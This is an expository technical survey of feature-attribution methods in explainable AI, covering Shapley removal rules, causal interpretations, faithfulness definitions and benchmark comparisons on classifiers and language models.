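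Han and colleagues argue that their framework gives these methods a common goal and explains why they disagree. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) adopt this view and add that researchers can prove results once for the framework instead of once for each method. The no-free-lunch theorem is an example of this benefit. But the framework explains disagreements as the result of different neighbourhoods and losses, and users still have to decide which ones match their question.

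Deng and colleagues suggest that a method compatible with more theoretical frameworks is more likely to be sound, though they caution that compatibility does not guarantee faithfulness in practice. By their count, the Shapley value fits five of seven frameworks and Integrated Gradients fits four. Overlap between the frameworks weakens this evidence. Their game-theoretic and feature-removal frameworks both describe the Shapley value as a summary of outputs for different sets of features, so fitting both is not independent support.

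Zhang and colleagues extend the comparison beyond input features, and their examples show that scores computed with the same formula can mean different things. Leave-one-out can remove a word from a review, a review from the training data, or a neuron from the network. The score is always a difference between two outputs, but removing a training review requires retraining the model, and the result describes how the model learned instead of what it used in one prediction. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) similarly notes that neighbouring research on explanations all examines how models respond but attaches different objects and meanings to the response.

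Identical scores can have different meanings. In the toy model, x1 gets a Shapley value of 0.5 because adding it raises the output by 1 in half of the possible orders. Integrated Gradients gives it 0.5 because the output responds to it at a rate of 1 along half of the line from the baseline. The surrogate at p = 0.5 gives it 0.5 because x2 is absent from half of the masks. All three descriptions are correct, but the score doesn't predict the effect of deleting x1, which would leave the output at 2 instead of lowering it to 1.5.

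## Does intervening on the input make an attribution causal?

A leave-one-out score looks like a causal claim: replace this feature, and the output changes by this much. Whether it is one depends on which causal question someone is asking. Suppose a lender's model uses only an applicant's salary, although the form also asks about education. Three questions about education have different answers:

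- **The input question:** what would the model output if someone edited the education entry on the form? The same as before, because the model ignores that entry.
- **The world question:** what would it output if the applicant had a different education? A degree might have led to a higher salary, so the output could change.
- **The computation question:** which steps did the model carry out on the form as submitted? It might have compared the salary with a threshold or looked it up in a table.

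An input intervention tests by experiment whether part of the input affects the model's output. The experimenter chooses the new value, so no hidden factor can explain both the edit and the change in output. The rest of the input has to stay fixed, and a model that answers randomly has to be run several times. The result holds only for the replacement value used, but it requires no assumptions about the data or the world. Even if the edited input is off-distribution, the measured change is a real effect on this model, though it may not be one that matters in practice.

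The world question also requires knowing how the features affect one another, and the computation question requires looking inside the model.

### Marginal and conditional removal

Many versions of the Shapley value fill in the absent features with values from the data, and there are two ways to draw these values:

$$F_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right], \qquad F_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

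S is the set of features present and S̄ the set of absent ones. *Marginal* removal draws values for S̄ regardless of the values in S, while *conditional* removal draws only values that occur together with those in S. The two rules agree if the features are independent.

An example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how they differ otherwise. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. At the input (1, 1):

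| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for x2 differs. Marginal removal still draws x1 as 0 half of the time, while conditional removal infers from x2 = 1 that x1 is also 1. Averaging over the two orders of adding features gives

$$\phi^{\text{marg}} = \left(\tfrac{0.5+0.5}{2},\; \tfrac{0+0}{2}\right) = (0.5,\, 0), \qquad \phi^{\text{cond}} = \left(\tfrac{0.5+0}{2},\; \tfrac{0.5+0}{2}\right) = (0.25,\, 0.25)$$

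### The argument for marginal removal

Janzing and colleagues object that conditional removal gives x2 a score of 0.25 even though the model never uses it. The null player property gives a score of zero to a feature that never changes the function F(S), whether or not the model uses that feature. Under conditional removal, adding x2 to the empty set raises F from 0.5 to 1, so the property doesn't require x2 to have a score of zero.

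They trace the problem to a confusion between seeing and setting. Seeing that x2 is 1 reveals that x1 is 1 as well, but setting x2 to 1 leaves x1 alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting a variable. Janzing and colleagues apply this to the numbers entered into the model, which they carefully separate from the real properties of the person or object. The entries cause the output, whatever the causal relations between the real properties may be. Setting some entries therefore leaves the others with their usual joint distribution:

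$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

The right-hand side is marginal removal. The original SHAP paper defined its values with conditional removal and used marginal removal as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal removal was correct all along, and they wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve it.

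They also tested both rules on linear models, including models fitted to 10,299 records from smartphone sensors, and found marginal removal more accurate. However, they defined the correct score as a feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly what marginal removal computes for a linear model. The test therefore assumes that marginal removal is correct.

### The argument for conditional removal

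*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues that models with the same behaviour on real data should get the same explanation. In the example above, the model g(x1, x2) = x2 makes the same predictions as f on every real record. Marginal removal gives (0.5, 0) for f and (0, 0.5) for g, whereas conditional removal gives (0.25, 0.25) for both. If x1 is an applicant's sex and x2 is a perfect proxy for it, switching from f to g reduces the marginal score for sex to zero without changing any decision.

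Frye and colleagues demonstrated this with a neural network that predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, but the overall marginal score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores for the two networks were similar.

They also built a test with a known answer. Each normal record had 20 noisy readings of one hidden bit, and in each outlier the first five readings followed the opposite bit. A detector identified the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five readings the highest scores. Marginal removal failed to rank them highest for about a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional removal failed far less often. Marginal removal had created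 new outliers by splicing readings from different records. Its scores still measured how changing the input affected the detector's output, but they depended on the detector's response to records that its users would never see.

A further argument concerns what conditional scores mean when a model is very accurate. If f(x) is the true probability of a label y given the whole input, then F_cond(S) is the true probability given only the features in S:

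$$F_{\text{cond}}(S) = p(y \mid x_S)$$

When features are removed conditionally, a feature's score reflects how much it helps to predict the label. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data by training 1,024 models, one for each subset of ten yes/no features, to predict whether people had used LSD. Shapley values computed from the accuracy of these models agreed with the conditional scores of a single model. Covert and colleagues likewise found precise connections with information theory only under conditional removal.

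### Does the purpose settle the choice?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither rule is better in general. They recommend marginal removal, which is "true to the model", for understanding a particular model, and conditional removal, which is "true to the data", for using a model to learn about the world.

Their first experiment used a logistic regression that predicts whether borrowers will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted log odds of default much more than following the conditional ranking. This was almost inevitable, because setting a feature to its average in such a model changes the log odds by exactly the size of its marginal score. The experiment also changes only the entries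 on the application form. If a real applicant closed a bank account, other entries might change too, so the effect of closing it is a question about the world rather than the model.

The other experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. A *Lasso* regression tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional scores spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. Chen and colleagues also tried marginal scores with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, and report that the model's own weights then spread the credit. For this purpose, changing the model can partly replace changing the removal rule.

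Conditional scores also depend on which features are included in the explanation, even if the model doesn't use them. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, it received credit and the other features' scores fell, although the model was the same. In the example f = x1, adding k perfect copies of x1 to the list would reduce x1's score from 0.5 to 0.5/(k + 1).

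I think "true to the data" can mislead, because conditional removal doesn't answer any of the three causal questions. It estimates the output to expect when only certain features are known. Seeing someone carry an umbrella helps predict rain, even though handing out umbrellas wouldn't cause it.

Researchers have not settled the matter. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy". Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, offer a compromise called ManifoldShap, which sets the present features as in marginal removal but discards any combination outside a region Z of realistic inputs:

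$$F(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z\right]$$

In the example, if Z contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), setting x2 to 1 leaves only inputs where x1 is also 1, and the scores are (0.25, 0.25). If x1 and x2 instead differ in 1% of records and Z includes those records, ManifoldShap gives the marginal scores, (0.5, 0), while conditional removal gives about (0.255, 0.245). The compromise therefore helps when some combinations are rare but possible. When two features are exact copies, no method restricted to realistic inputs can identify which one the model uses.

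### Changing the world

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) addresses the world question by applying do(·) to the real features, which may affect one another. The result depends on how x1 and x2 came to be equal:

| Why x1 and x2 are equal | Output when x2 is set to 1 | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| a common cause sets both | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| x1 causes x2 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| x2 causes x1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |

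If x2 causes x1, one can also count only the order that puts x2 first. This *asymmetric* version gives (0, 0.5), so all the credit goes to a feature that the model never uses directly. The model and data are the same in every row. Querying the model cannot determine which row is correct, because that depends on the causal relationship between the features in the world.

### What the counterfactual theorem proves

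The world question is especially difficult for text, because a restaurant review has no entry for "quality of the food" that someone could edit. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, study the effect of such concepts on a classifier. They define the effect of changing a concept C from c to c′ as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(C = c')\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(C = c)\right]$$

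A true counterfactual is the review the same person would have written about worse food. Nobody can observe that review, so Gat and colleagues approximate it by having a language model rewrite the original or by finding a similar review with a different value of the concept.

They call a method *order-faithful* if, on average over datasets, it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. Their theorem has two parts:

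1. A method that uses approximate counterfactuals is always order-faithful.
2. For any non-causal method and any process that generates the data, one can slightly modify the process and find a model and two changes that the method ranks incorrectly.

The first part assumes that approximation errors don't change the classifier's output on average. The proof is then short, because the errors cancel and the average estimate equals the true effect. The researchers also need a causal graph (a diagram of which concepts affect which) detailed enough to determine the effects.

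A small example shows why the second part is plausible. Let the classifier be f = x1 + 0.5·x3, where each feature is 1 if certain phrases appear in a review and 0 if they don't. In one world, good food causes both x1 and x2 to be 1. In another, good food causes only x2 to be 1, while the restaurant's high prices cause both the good food and x1. Both worlds produce the same records, because x1, x2 and the quality of the food always match. But improving the food raises the output by 1 in the first world and doesn't change it in the second. If good service sets x3 to 1, it raises the output by 0.5 in both. A method that uses only the records has to rank food and service the same way in both worlds, so its ranking is wrong in one of them.

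The published proof uses a model with direct access to the hidden cause, which an ordinary text classifier lacks. The proof also gives its two added terms the wrong signs, so they raise the effect they are supposed to lower. Reversing both signs corrects the error.

Gat and colleagues define a non-causal method as any function of the recorded inputs, the model's outputs and the values of the concept. LIME runs the model on new inputs and gradient methods differentiate it, so both use information that the records don't contain. The theorem therefore does not show that either is unfaithful. The first part of the theorem doesn't automatically apply to leave-one-out, because a review with a word missing may be a poor approximation of what its writer would have written.

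The method also assumes that errors in the rewrites average zero, which is demanding. Gat and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite a patient's message so that the cough was milder, and told it that the cough could affect the patient's sore throat. One rewrite made the sore throat milder too, but another barely changed it. If rewrites regularly omit such consequences, they underestimate the effect. Suppose the true effects of two changes are 0.5 and 0.4, and the rewrites underestimate only the larger one, by 0.2. The method would then rank the two changes in the wrong order, however many rewrites it averaged.

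### A feature can be removable and still have been used

Intervening on the input can also fail to show how a model computes its answer. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to decide whether one digit appears more often than another in a sequence. For example, it might have to decide whether 8, 8, 8, 1, 3 contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer returns a single 8. Leave-one-out, if based only on the yes/no answer, gives every digit a score of zero because no single removal changes that answer.

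The network answered correctly more than 99% of the time, so it must have used all the 8s and 1s. The search's result therefore shows the hindsight bias that DiffMask was designed to avoid, because a digit can be unnecessary in retrospect and still have been used. De Cao and colleagues examined the internal states and found that one layer separates the relevant digits from the rest and a later layer counts them.

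DiffMask predicts its masks from these internal states. At the first layer it keeps every digit, and at the next it drops those that are neither 8 nor 1. This matches the filtering and counting steps, but it shows only that the internal states contain enough information to identify an unnecessary digit, not that later layers ignore it.

The intervention's result is correct despite the objection, since removing the 3, or any one of the 8s, leaves the answer unchanged. But it is a mistake to conclude from this that the network didn't use those digits.

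Even testing every possible input cannot distinguish two programs that compute the same outputs in different ways. One program might count the 8s and the 1s separately and then compare the totals, while another might keep a running difference. Both give the same output for every sequence, so every input intervention gives them the same scores. Telling them apart requires examining or changing their internal states. De Cao and colleagues have a version of DiffMask that masks a model's internal states.

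### Do surrogates and gradients inherit a causal meaning?

A surrogate fitted to random masks can have a causal interpretation. Independent, equally weighted masks amount to a randomised experiment on the model, so the coefficients estimate how changing each feature affects the output, averaged over masks of the other features. Limiting the explanation to a few features can undermine this interpretation, because a feature with a real effect may get a score of zero.

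There is less reason to call an attribution causal when it comes from a surrogate fitted to existing records. In the example f = x1, where x2 always equals x1, any two weights that add up to 1 reproduce every output. A regression that penalizes large weights would give (0.5, 0.5), even though changing x2 has no effect on the model's output. This happens because the records never vary one feature without the other, not because the surrogate is linear, since the model is linear too.

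A gradient also has a causal meaning, as the limit of smaller and smaller interventions on one feature. Sarpong and Commey instead describe most attribution methods, including all gradient methods, as associational unless we make assumptions about how the data arose. This is correct for the world question but too strict for the input question, because the derivative describes how the model responds to a change in its input, wherever the data came from. However, the derivative describes only very small changes, so it may not predict the effect of removing the feature.

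Gat and colleagues say Integrated Gradients has a "natural causal interpretation" because it compares the input with a baseline. This interpretation applies most clearly to the sum of the scores, which equals the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. An individual score need not match the effect of replacing that feature alone with its baseline value. For example, with a baseline of zero, the features of x1·x2² at (1, 1) get scores of 1/3 and 2/3, but setting either one to zero lowers the output by 1.

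### Faithfulness to a stated set of interventions

One response is to make faithfulness relative to the interventions that someone cares about. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, do this in a paper from Guide Labs, which developed the language model Steerling-8B. They define an attribution as faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

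- **Agreement:** the scores predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within ξ.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered the altered inputs that these interventions produce.

If Δ is the observed change in output and Δ̂ is the change predicted from the scores, agreement requires |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ.

According to the paper, gradient methods fail agreement because they measure tiny changes while people usually care about large ones, and perturbation methods fail validity because their baselines are off-distribution. The toy model f(x) = min(1, x1 + x2) + min(1, 2x3) at (1, 1, 1) can test the claim about agreement. In the table, the predicted effect of changing several inputs together is the sum of their scores, and the predicted effect of a partial change is proportional to its size. The gradient column uses gradient × input.

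| Intervention | Observed drop | Leave-one-out (0, 0, 1) | Shapley value (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Gradient (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set x1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| set x3 to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| set x1 and x2 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lower x3 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, leave-one-out passes if the family contains only single removals but fails if it also includes pairs. The Shapley value predicts the pair correctly but fails on x1 alone. The gradient fails when x3 is removed but is the only one of the three to predict the small change correctly. Under this definition, whether gradient methods fail agreement depends on the interventions and the tolerance. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues partly concede this when they write that gradients can be a useful proxy if the model is approximately linear over the change. Their better-supported claim is that ordinary training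 doesn't guarantee this linearity and that users may have no way to check it.

Gradients may be less valid for language models. They best predict the effects of slightly shifting word embeddings, but ordinary training never includes such shifts. Adding noise to the embeddings during training could address this.

The definition still doesn't settle how the output is computed, since two programs that compute the same function either both satisfy it or both fail it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues therefore add several requirements for what they call *inherent interpretability*, including that the attributed variables take part in the computation that produces the output. They do not claim that this makes the whole model understandable.

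Steerling-8B meets the validity condition for missing words because it is trained to fill in text in which a special mask has replaced random words. Its input scores are leave-one-out scores with this mask as the baseline. Training with masks also affects the dispute over absent features. Suppose a model learns to predict a label equal to x1 while either entry may be masked. When x1 is masked and x2 = 1 is visible, its best prediction is 1, because the two entries always match. Its outputs for the four sets of visible features are then the same as in the conditional column of the first table, and the Shapley values are (0.25, 0.25). Janzing and colleagues' objection no longer applies, because this model uses x2 when x1 is missing. But masking either entry alone leaves the output at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are zero.

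## Do the families give different results in tests?

Most tests of attributions are input interventions. The tester removes the features with the highest scores, reruns the model and checks whether the output changes a lot. A method that computes its scores by removing features may therefore have an advantage over one that uses derivatives, and the choice of test can determine which family scores better.

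### Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency

A *deletion* test removes features one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the output after each step. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly. An *insertion* test starts from the baseline and adds features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. Testers usually summarise each output curve by the area under it.

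The ERASER benchmark uses two related measures for a rationale R, which is the set of top-scoring words. With F(S) again standing for the output when only the features in S are present, they are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(D) - F(D \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = F(D) - F(R)$$

where D is the set of all features. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words should hurt the prediction. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the important words should be enough by themselves.

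Two rationales can have the same comprehensiveness but different sufficiency. In the toy model f(x) = min(1, x1 + x2) + min(1, 2x3) at (1, 1, 1), the rationales {x1, x3} and {x1, x2} both have a comprehensiveness of 1. But {x1, x3} preserves the full output of 2, so its sufficiency is 0, while {x1, x2} preserves an output of only 1, so its sufficiency is 1.

### Why the test can favour one kind of method

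No method can beat leave-one-out in a deletion test that removes a single feature, as long as leave-one-out uses the same baseline and output as the test. This is because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each feature and ranks the most damaging removal first. Huang and Chan make a similar point about Value Zeroing, which zeroes each word's representation inside the model and measures the effect. They write that, in theory, it should be the upper bound in deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability.

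This is true for the first removal but not always for later ones. If the second term of the toy model counted half as much, the leave-one-out scores would be (0, 0, 0.5). Removing x3 and then x1 would lower the output by 0.5, whereas removing x1 and x2 would lower it by 1. When features are redundant, leave-one-out can therefore score worse than another method, even on a test that closely resembles it.

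Replacing deletion with small changes can reverse a ranking even when the model is linear. In the house-price model from the discussion of gradients, setting the area to zero lowers the price by 200,000, and setting the number of bathrooms to zero lowers it by 10,000. But changing the area by one unit moves the price by only 2,000, while changing the number of bathrooms by one still moves it by 10,000. Methods that rank area first therefore score better on a deletion test, and methods that rank bathrooms first score better on a test that adds the same amount of noise to each feature.

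Han and colleagues found this pattern in 2022 with neural networks trained on two datasets. One had 2,938 records of life expectancy in different countries, with 20 features, and the other had 9,871 home-equity credit applications, with 24 features. For 100 test records, they ranked the features by each method and altered the most or least important ones by setting them to zero or adding Gaussian noise. Altering the most important features should change the output a lot, and altering the least important ones should barely change it.

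| Test | Methods that did best |
|---|---|
| Set features to zero | LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients, gradient × input |
| Add Gaussian noise | plain gradient, SmoothGrad |

The methods that do best when a test replaces inputs with zeros come from all three families. They all estimate contributions relative to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad estimate weights. Han and colleagues conclude that the alterations used in a test directly determine how well each method does. They explain this with the no-free-lunch theorem, but the split occurs even in the simple house-price model.

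### Planted ground truth

Researchers can avoid this circularity by building a model whose important features are known in advance and checking whether a method finds them. Ribeiro and colleagues did this with classifiers that used at most ten words per prediction, and Frye and colleagues with readings of a hidden bit.

Planted ground truth shows which features a model uses, but the tester still has to decide what the correct scores are. In another experiment, Han and colleagues trained a linear regression on the life-expectancy data, so they knew every weight. The methods split into the same two groups as in the test with zeros and noise. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad pass and the other five methods fail if the correct scores are the weights, and the results reverse if the correct scores are the contributions.

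Models whose correct attributions are known also tend to be simple or artificial. A method that gives correct attributions for a linear regression might still fail on a language model, for which the correct attributions are unknown.

### Off-distribution inputs and retraining

Deletion tests create off-distribution inputs, just as input interventions do. In 2021, Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal argued that a model's response to such inputs depends partly on its random starting weights and other accidents of training, so explanations and test scores based on those responses do too. Readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. To address this problem, they trained the model on masked texts as well as complete ones, as Vafa and colleagues did.

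They also compared LIME, Anchors, Integrated Gradients and several search methods on six text-classification datasets. Only their own local search consistently beat a random search for the best set of words. It is designed to optimise the same quantities the test measures, so its success is less surprising than the failure of the other methods.

Retraining is another way to make the altered inputs familiar. In *remove and retrain* (ROAR), introduced by Sara Hooker and colleagues, the tester removes the highest-scoring features from the data, trains a new model on what remains and measures how far accuracy falls below the original model's. Because the new model has learned from altered inputs, their unfamiliarity can't explain the drop.

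But the test then measures how useful the features are for learning the task, which may differ from how the original model used them. Suppose x1 and x2 are identical in every record and the original model uses only x1. A correct attribution ranks x1 first. When the tester removes x1 and retrains, the new model uses x2 and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution appears wrong. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) adds the practical objection that people often need explanations for models they can't access and therefore can't retrain.

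### Soft masking

*Soft masking* keeps the original model but makes the alterations less drastic. Zhixue Zhao and Nikolaos Aletras proposed it in 2023 for text models. The tester rescales each word's score to between 0 and 1 and uses it as the probability of keeping the word's embedding or parts of it, rather than removing the top-scored words completely. Soft sufficiency measures how well the output is preserved when high-scored words are likely to be kept. Soft comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when they are likely to be removed. Higher is better for both.

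Huang and Chan found a flaw in this procedure. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, so a method with larger scores keeps more of the text. For example, one method might score the words of a four-word review 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and another might give the squares of these scores, 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 2 words on average and the second keeps 1.26. The test would probably rate the first as more sufficient only because it keeps more words.

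The effect was large in practice. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average, DeepLIFT kept 20 and Value Zeroing kept 8. Soft sufficiency was 0.132 for random scores, 0.087 for DeepLIFT and 0.032 for Value Zeroing.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share π of the words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

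Here s_i is the score of word i and m is the number of words. In the four-word example with π = 0.5, α is 1 for the first method and 0.5 for the second, and applying α makes their scores identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

The correction makes the comparison fairer, but a text with some embeddings set to zero is still not a normal text. Scores that work well as probabilities of keeping a word also still do better on the test, and most attribution methods were not designed to produce such scores.

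### Results on older classifiers

The 2020 study by Atanasova and colleagues remains one of the broadest comparisons of the three families. It used a convolutional network, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads text word by word) and BERT, a transformer. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, classifying film reviews and classifying the sentiment of tweets. The faithfulness test was a deletion test that masked from 0% to 100% of the words, in steps of 10%, and measured the drop in the classifier's performance.

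Atanasova and colleagues found gradient methods the most faithful, even though the test removed words, so removal-based methods don't always score best on removal-based tests. Their overall score also favoured gradient methods, but it is harder to interpret because it includes faithfulness, agreement with annotators, the ability to predict the model's confidence, and two measures of consistency. On film reviews with BERT, random attributions averaged 0.517 overall, higher than leave-one-out at 0.323 and Shapley sampling at 0.481.

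The study also shows how much a small implementation choice can matter. Atanasova and colleagues reduced each word's vector of gradient scores to a single number in two ways, by averaging its entries and by taking its length. The overall scores for BERT on pairs of sentences were:

| Method | Average | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.772 | 0.781 |
| Gradient × input | 0.364 | 0.796 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.468 | 0.782 |

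The difference of 0.43 between the two versions of gradient × input is larger than the gap of 0.29 between LIME, the best method in this test, and leave-one-out. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging smooths out the differences between words. Cancellation could contribute to this, since a word whose numbers are 1 and −1 has an average of 0 but a length of about 1.41. The length version did better in this test even though it discards the sign, which averaging preserves. Averaging also ranks words in the same order as adding the numbers up, which is what completeness requires.

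Guided backpropagation also did well when combined by length, although its image maps had done badly in Adebayo and colleagues' sanity check. A method with a high average across several desirable properties may still fail on an important one.

### How often do methods disagree?

Agreement between methods can be measured without knowing the correct answer. Krishna and colleagues began by interviewing 25 data scientists who used attributions at work. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They looked mainly at which features ranked highest, in what order and with which signs. All but one said that score sizes were not directly comparable across methods.

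Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. *Rank agreement* also requires the shared features to have the same rank in both. They applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods (the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad) to models for tabular, text and image data.

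The tests on tables used a version of the COMPAS data with seven features for each of 4,937 defendants, and the German Credit data, which had twenty features. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. The first pair measures weights and the second measures contributions, so that division also exists within the gradient family. For a neural network on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on some of the records.

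Feature agreement was higher on these data, but Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the measure can't fall below 0.6.

For an LSTM that sorted news articles by topic, the gradient methods agreed more with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP, so the results did differ by family in this test. Rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were about 0.2 to 0.4.

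For the image classifier ResNet-18, the rank correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP was 0.8977, while that between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. This comparison can't separate the effect of the family from the effect of the features, because the two surrogate methods scored super-pixels and the two gradient methods scored individual pixels, which are far more numerous and noisier.

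Krishna and colleagues also showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. When a disagreement involved KernelSHAP, participants chose it 66.7% of the time.

Disagreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is wrong, since 2,000 and 200,000 are both correct numbers for the area of the house. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models with agreement between explanation methods as an additional objective. This could spare users some confusion, but it changes the model, and agreement wouldn't prove that both methods are right, because they could agree on scores that don't predict the effect of an intervention.

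### Results on language models

Recent comparisons use newer models, but their results still depend heavily on the test. Huang and Chan tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on two sentiment datasets, one set of yes/no questions and two writing tasks. Besides the methods already mentioned, they included ReAGent, which replaces words with suggestions from a second language model, and their own Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention.

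The table gives average results for Llama. The deletion and insertion columns cover the three classification datasets and measure how readily the answer flips as the tester removes or adds 5% of the words at a time. The last two columns cover all five datasets and use soft masking with the correction for the number of words kept.

| Method | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) | Soft comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
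|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | **0.286** | 0.150 | 0.766 | 0.495 |
| ReAGent | 0.237 | 0.211 | 0.761 | 0.459 |
| Plain gradient | 0.246 | 0.152 | 0.878 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.878 | 0.504 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.245 | 0.153 | 0.864 | 0.504 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.265 | **0.142** | 0.887 | **0.505** |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.269 | 0.175 | **0.919** | 0.487 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.779 | 0.427 |

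Value Zeroing did best on the deletion test, as expected from how it works, but its lead came from the sentiment datasets. On the yes/no questions it scored 0.249, behind the plain gradient at 0.296. On film reviews it beat the plain gradient, which scored 0.168, slightly worse than random scores at 0.177.

Grad-ELLM's first place in soft comprehensiveness also depends on the yes/no questions, which produced much larger numbers than the other datasets and dominate the average. Without them, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55 and Value Zeroing 0.57. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also set Grad-ELLM to use the number of layers that scored best on these same soft measures, while the competing methods mostly ran with default settings.

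On Mistral, average soft comprehensiveness ranged only from 0.490 to 0.520. Random scores got 0.499, which was better than the plain gradient and gradient × input. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Grad-ELLM came first with 0.420, and random scores got 0.377, ahead of DeepLIFT, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients.

Another variant of the test holds the model's attention weights at their original values while masking the words, so the model can't redirect its attention to the remaining words. For Llama, this moved Value Zeroing to first place in soft comprehensiveness, with a score of 0.532, and dropped Grad-ELLM to 0.500.

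Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compared their method Noiser with nine others on six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. One task was to complete facts, such as the sport that LeBron James plays. Another, LongRA, tested whether a model could connect two related words despite a distracting sentence between them, and the third was to continue Wikipedia biographies. Their score adds the soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each on a logarithmic scale relative to random scores, so 0 means no better than random. The averages over the six models were:

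| Family | Method | Facts | LongRA | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Noiser | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |
| Intervention | Leave-one-out | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Surrogate | LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| Gradient | Gradient × input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Gradient | DeepLIFT | 0.52 | 2.58 | 1.89 |
| Gradient | Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Gradient | GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 1.95 | 1.52 |
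| Gradient | Sequential Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 |

Noiser came first on every task. However, the tests used the uncorrected versions of the soft measures, so some of its lead may come from the number of words its scores keep. Noiser also computes its scores by disturbing embeddings, much as the test evaluates them by masking embeddings. On LongRA, eight of the nine competing methods have identical scores, to four decimal places, for the Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. This looks like a copying error, so the averages in that column may be unreliable.

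Ghasemi Madani and colleagues added a test called *answerability*, which checks whether a second language model, Llama-3.3-70B, can produce the original answer from the top half of the words. They describe this as a measure of plausibility. It shows whether the selected words are informative to another model, which might produce the answer "basketball" from "LeBron" alone, regardless of which words the first model used.

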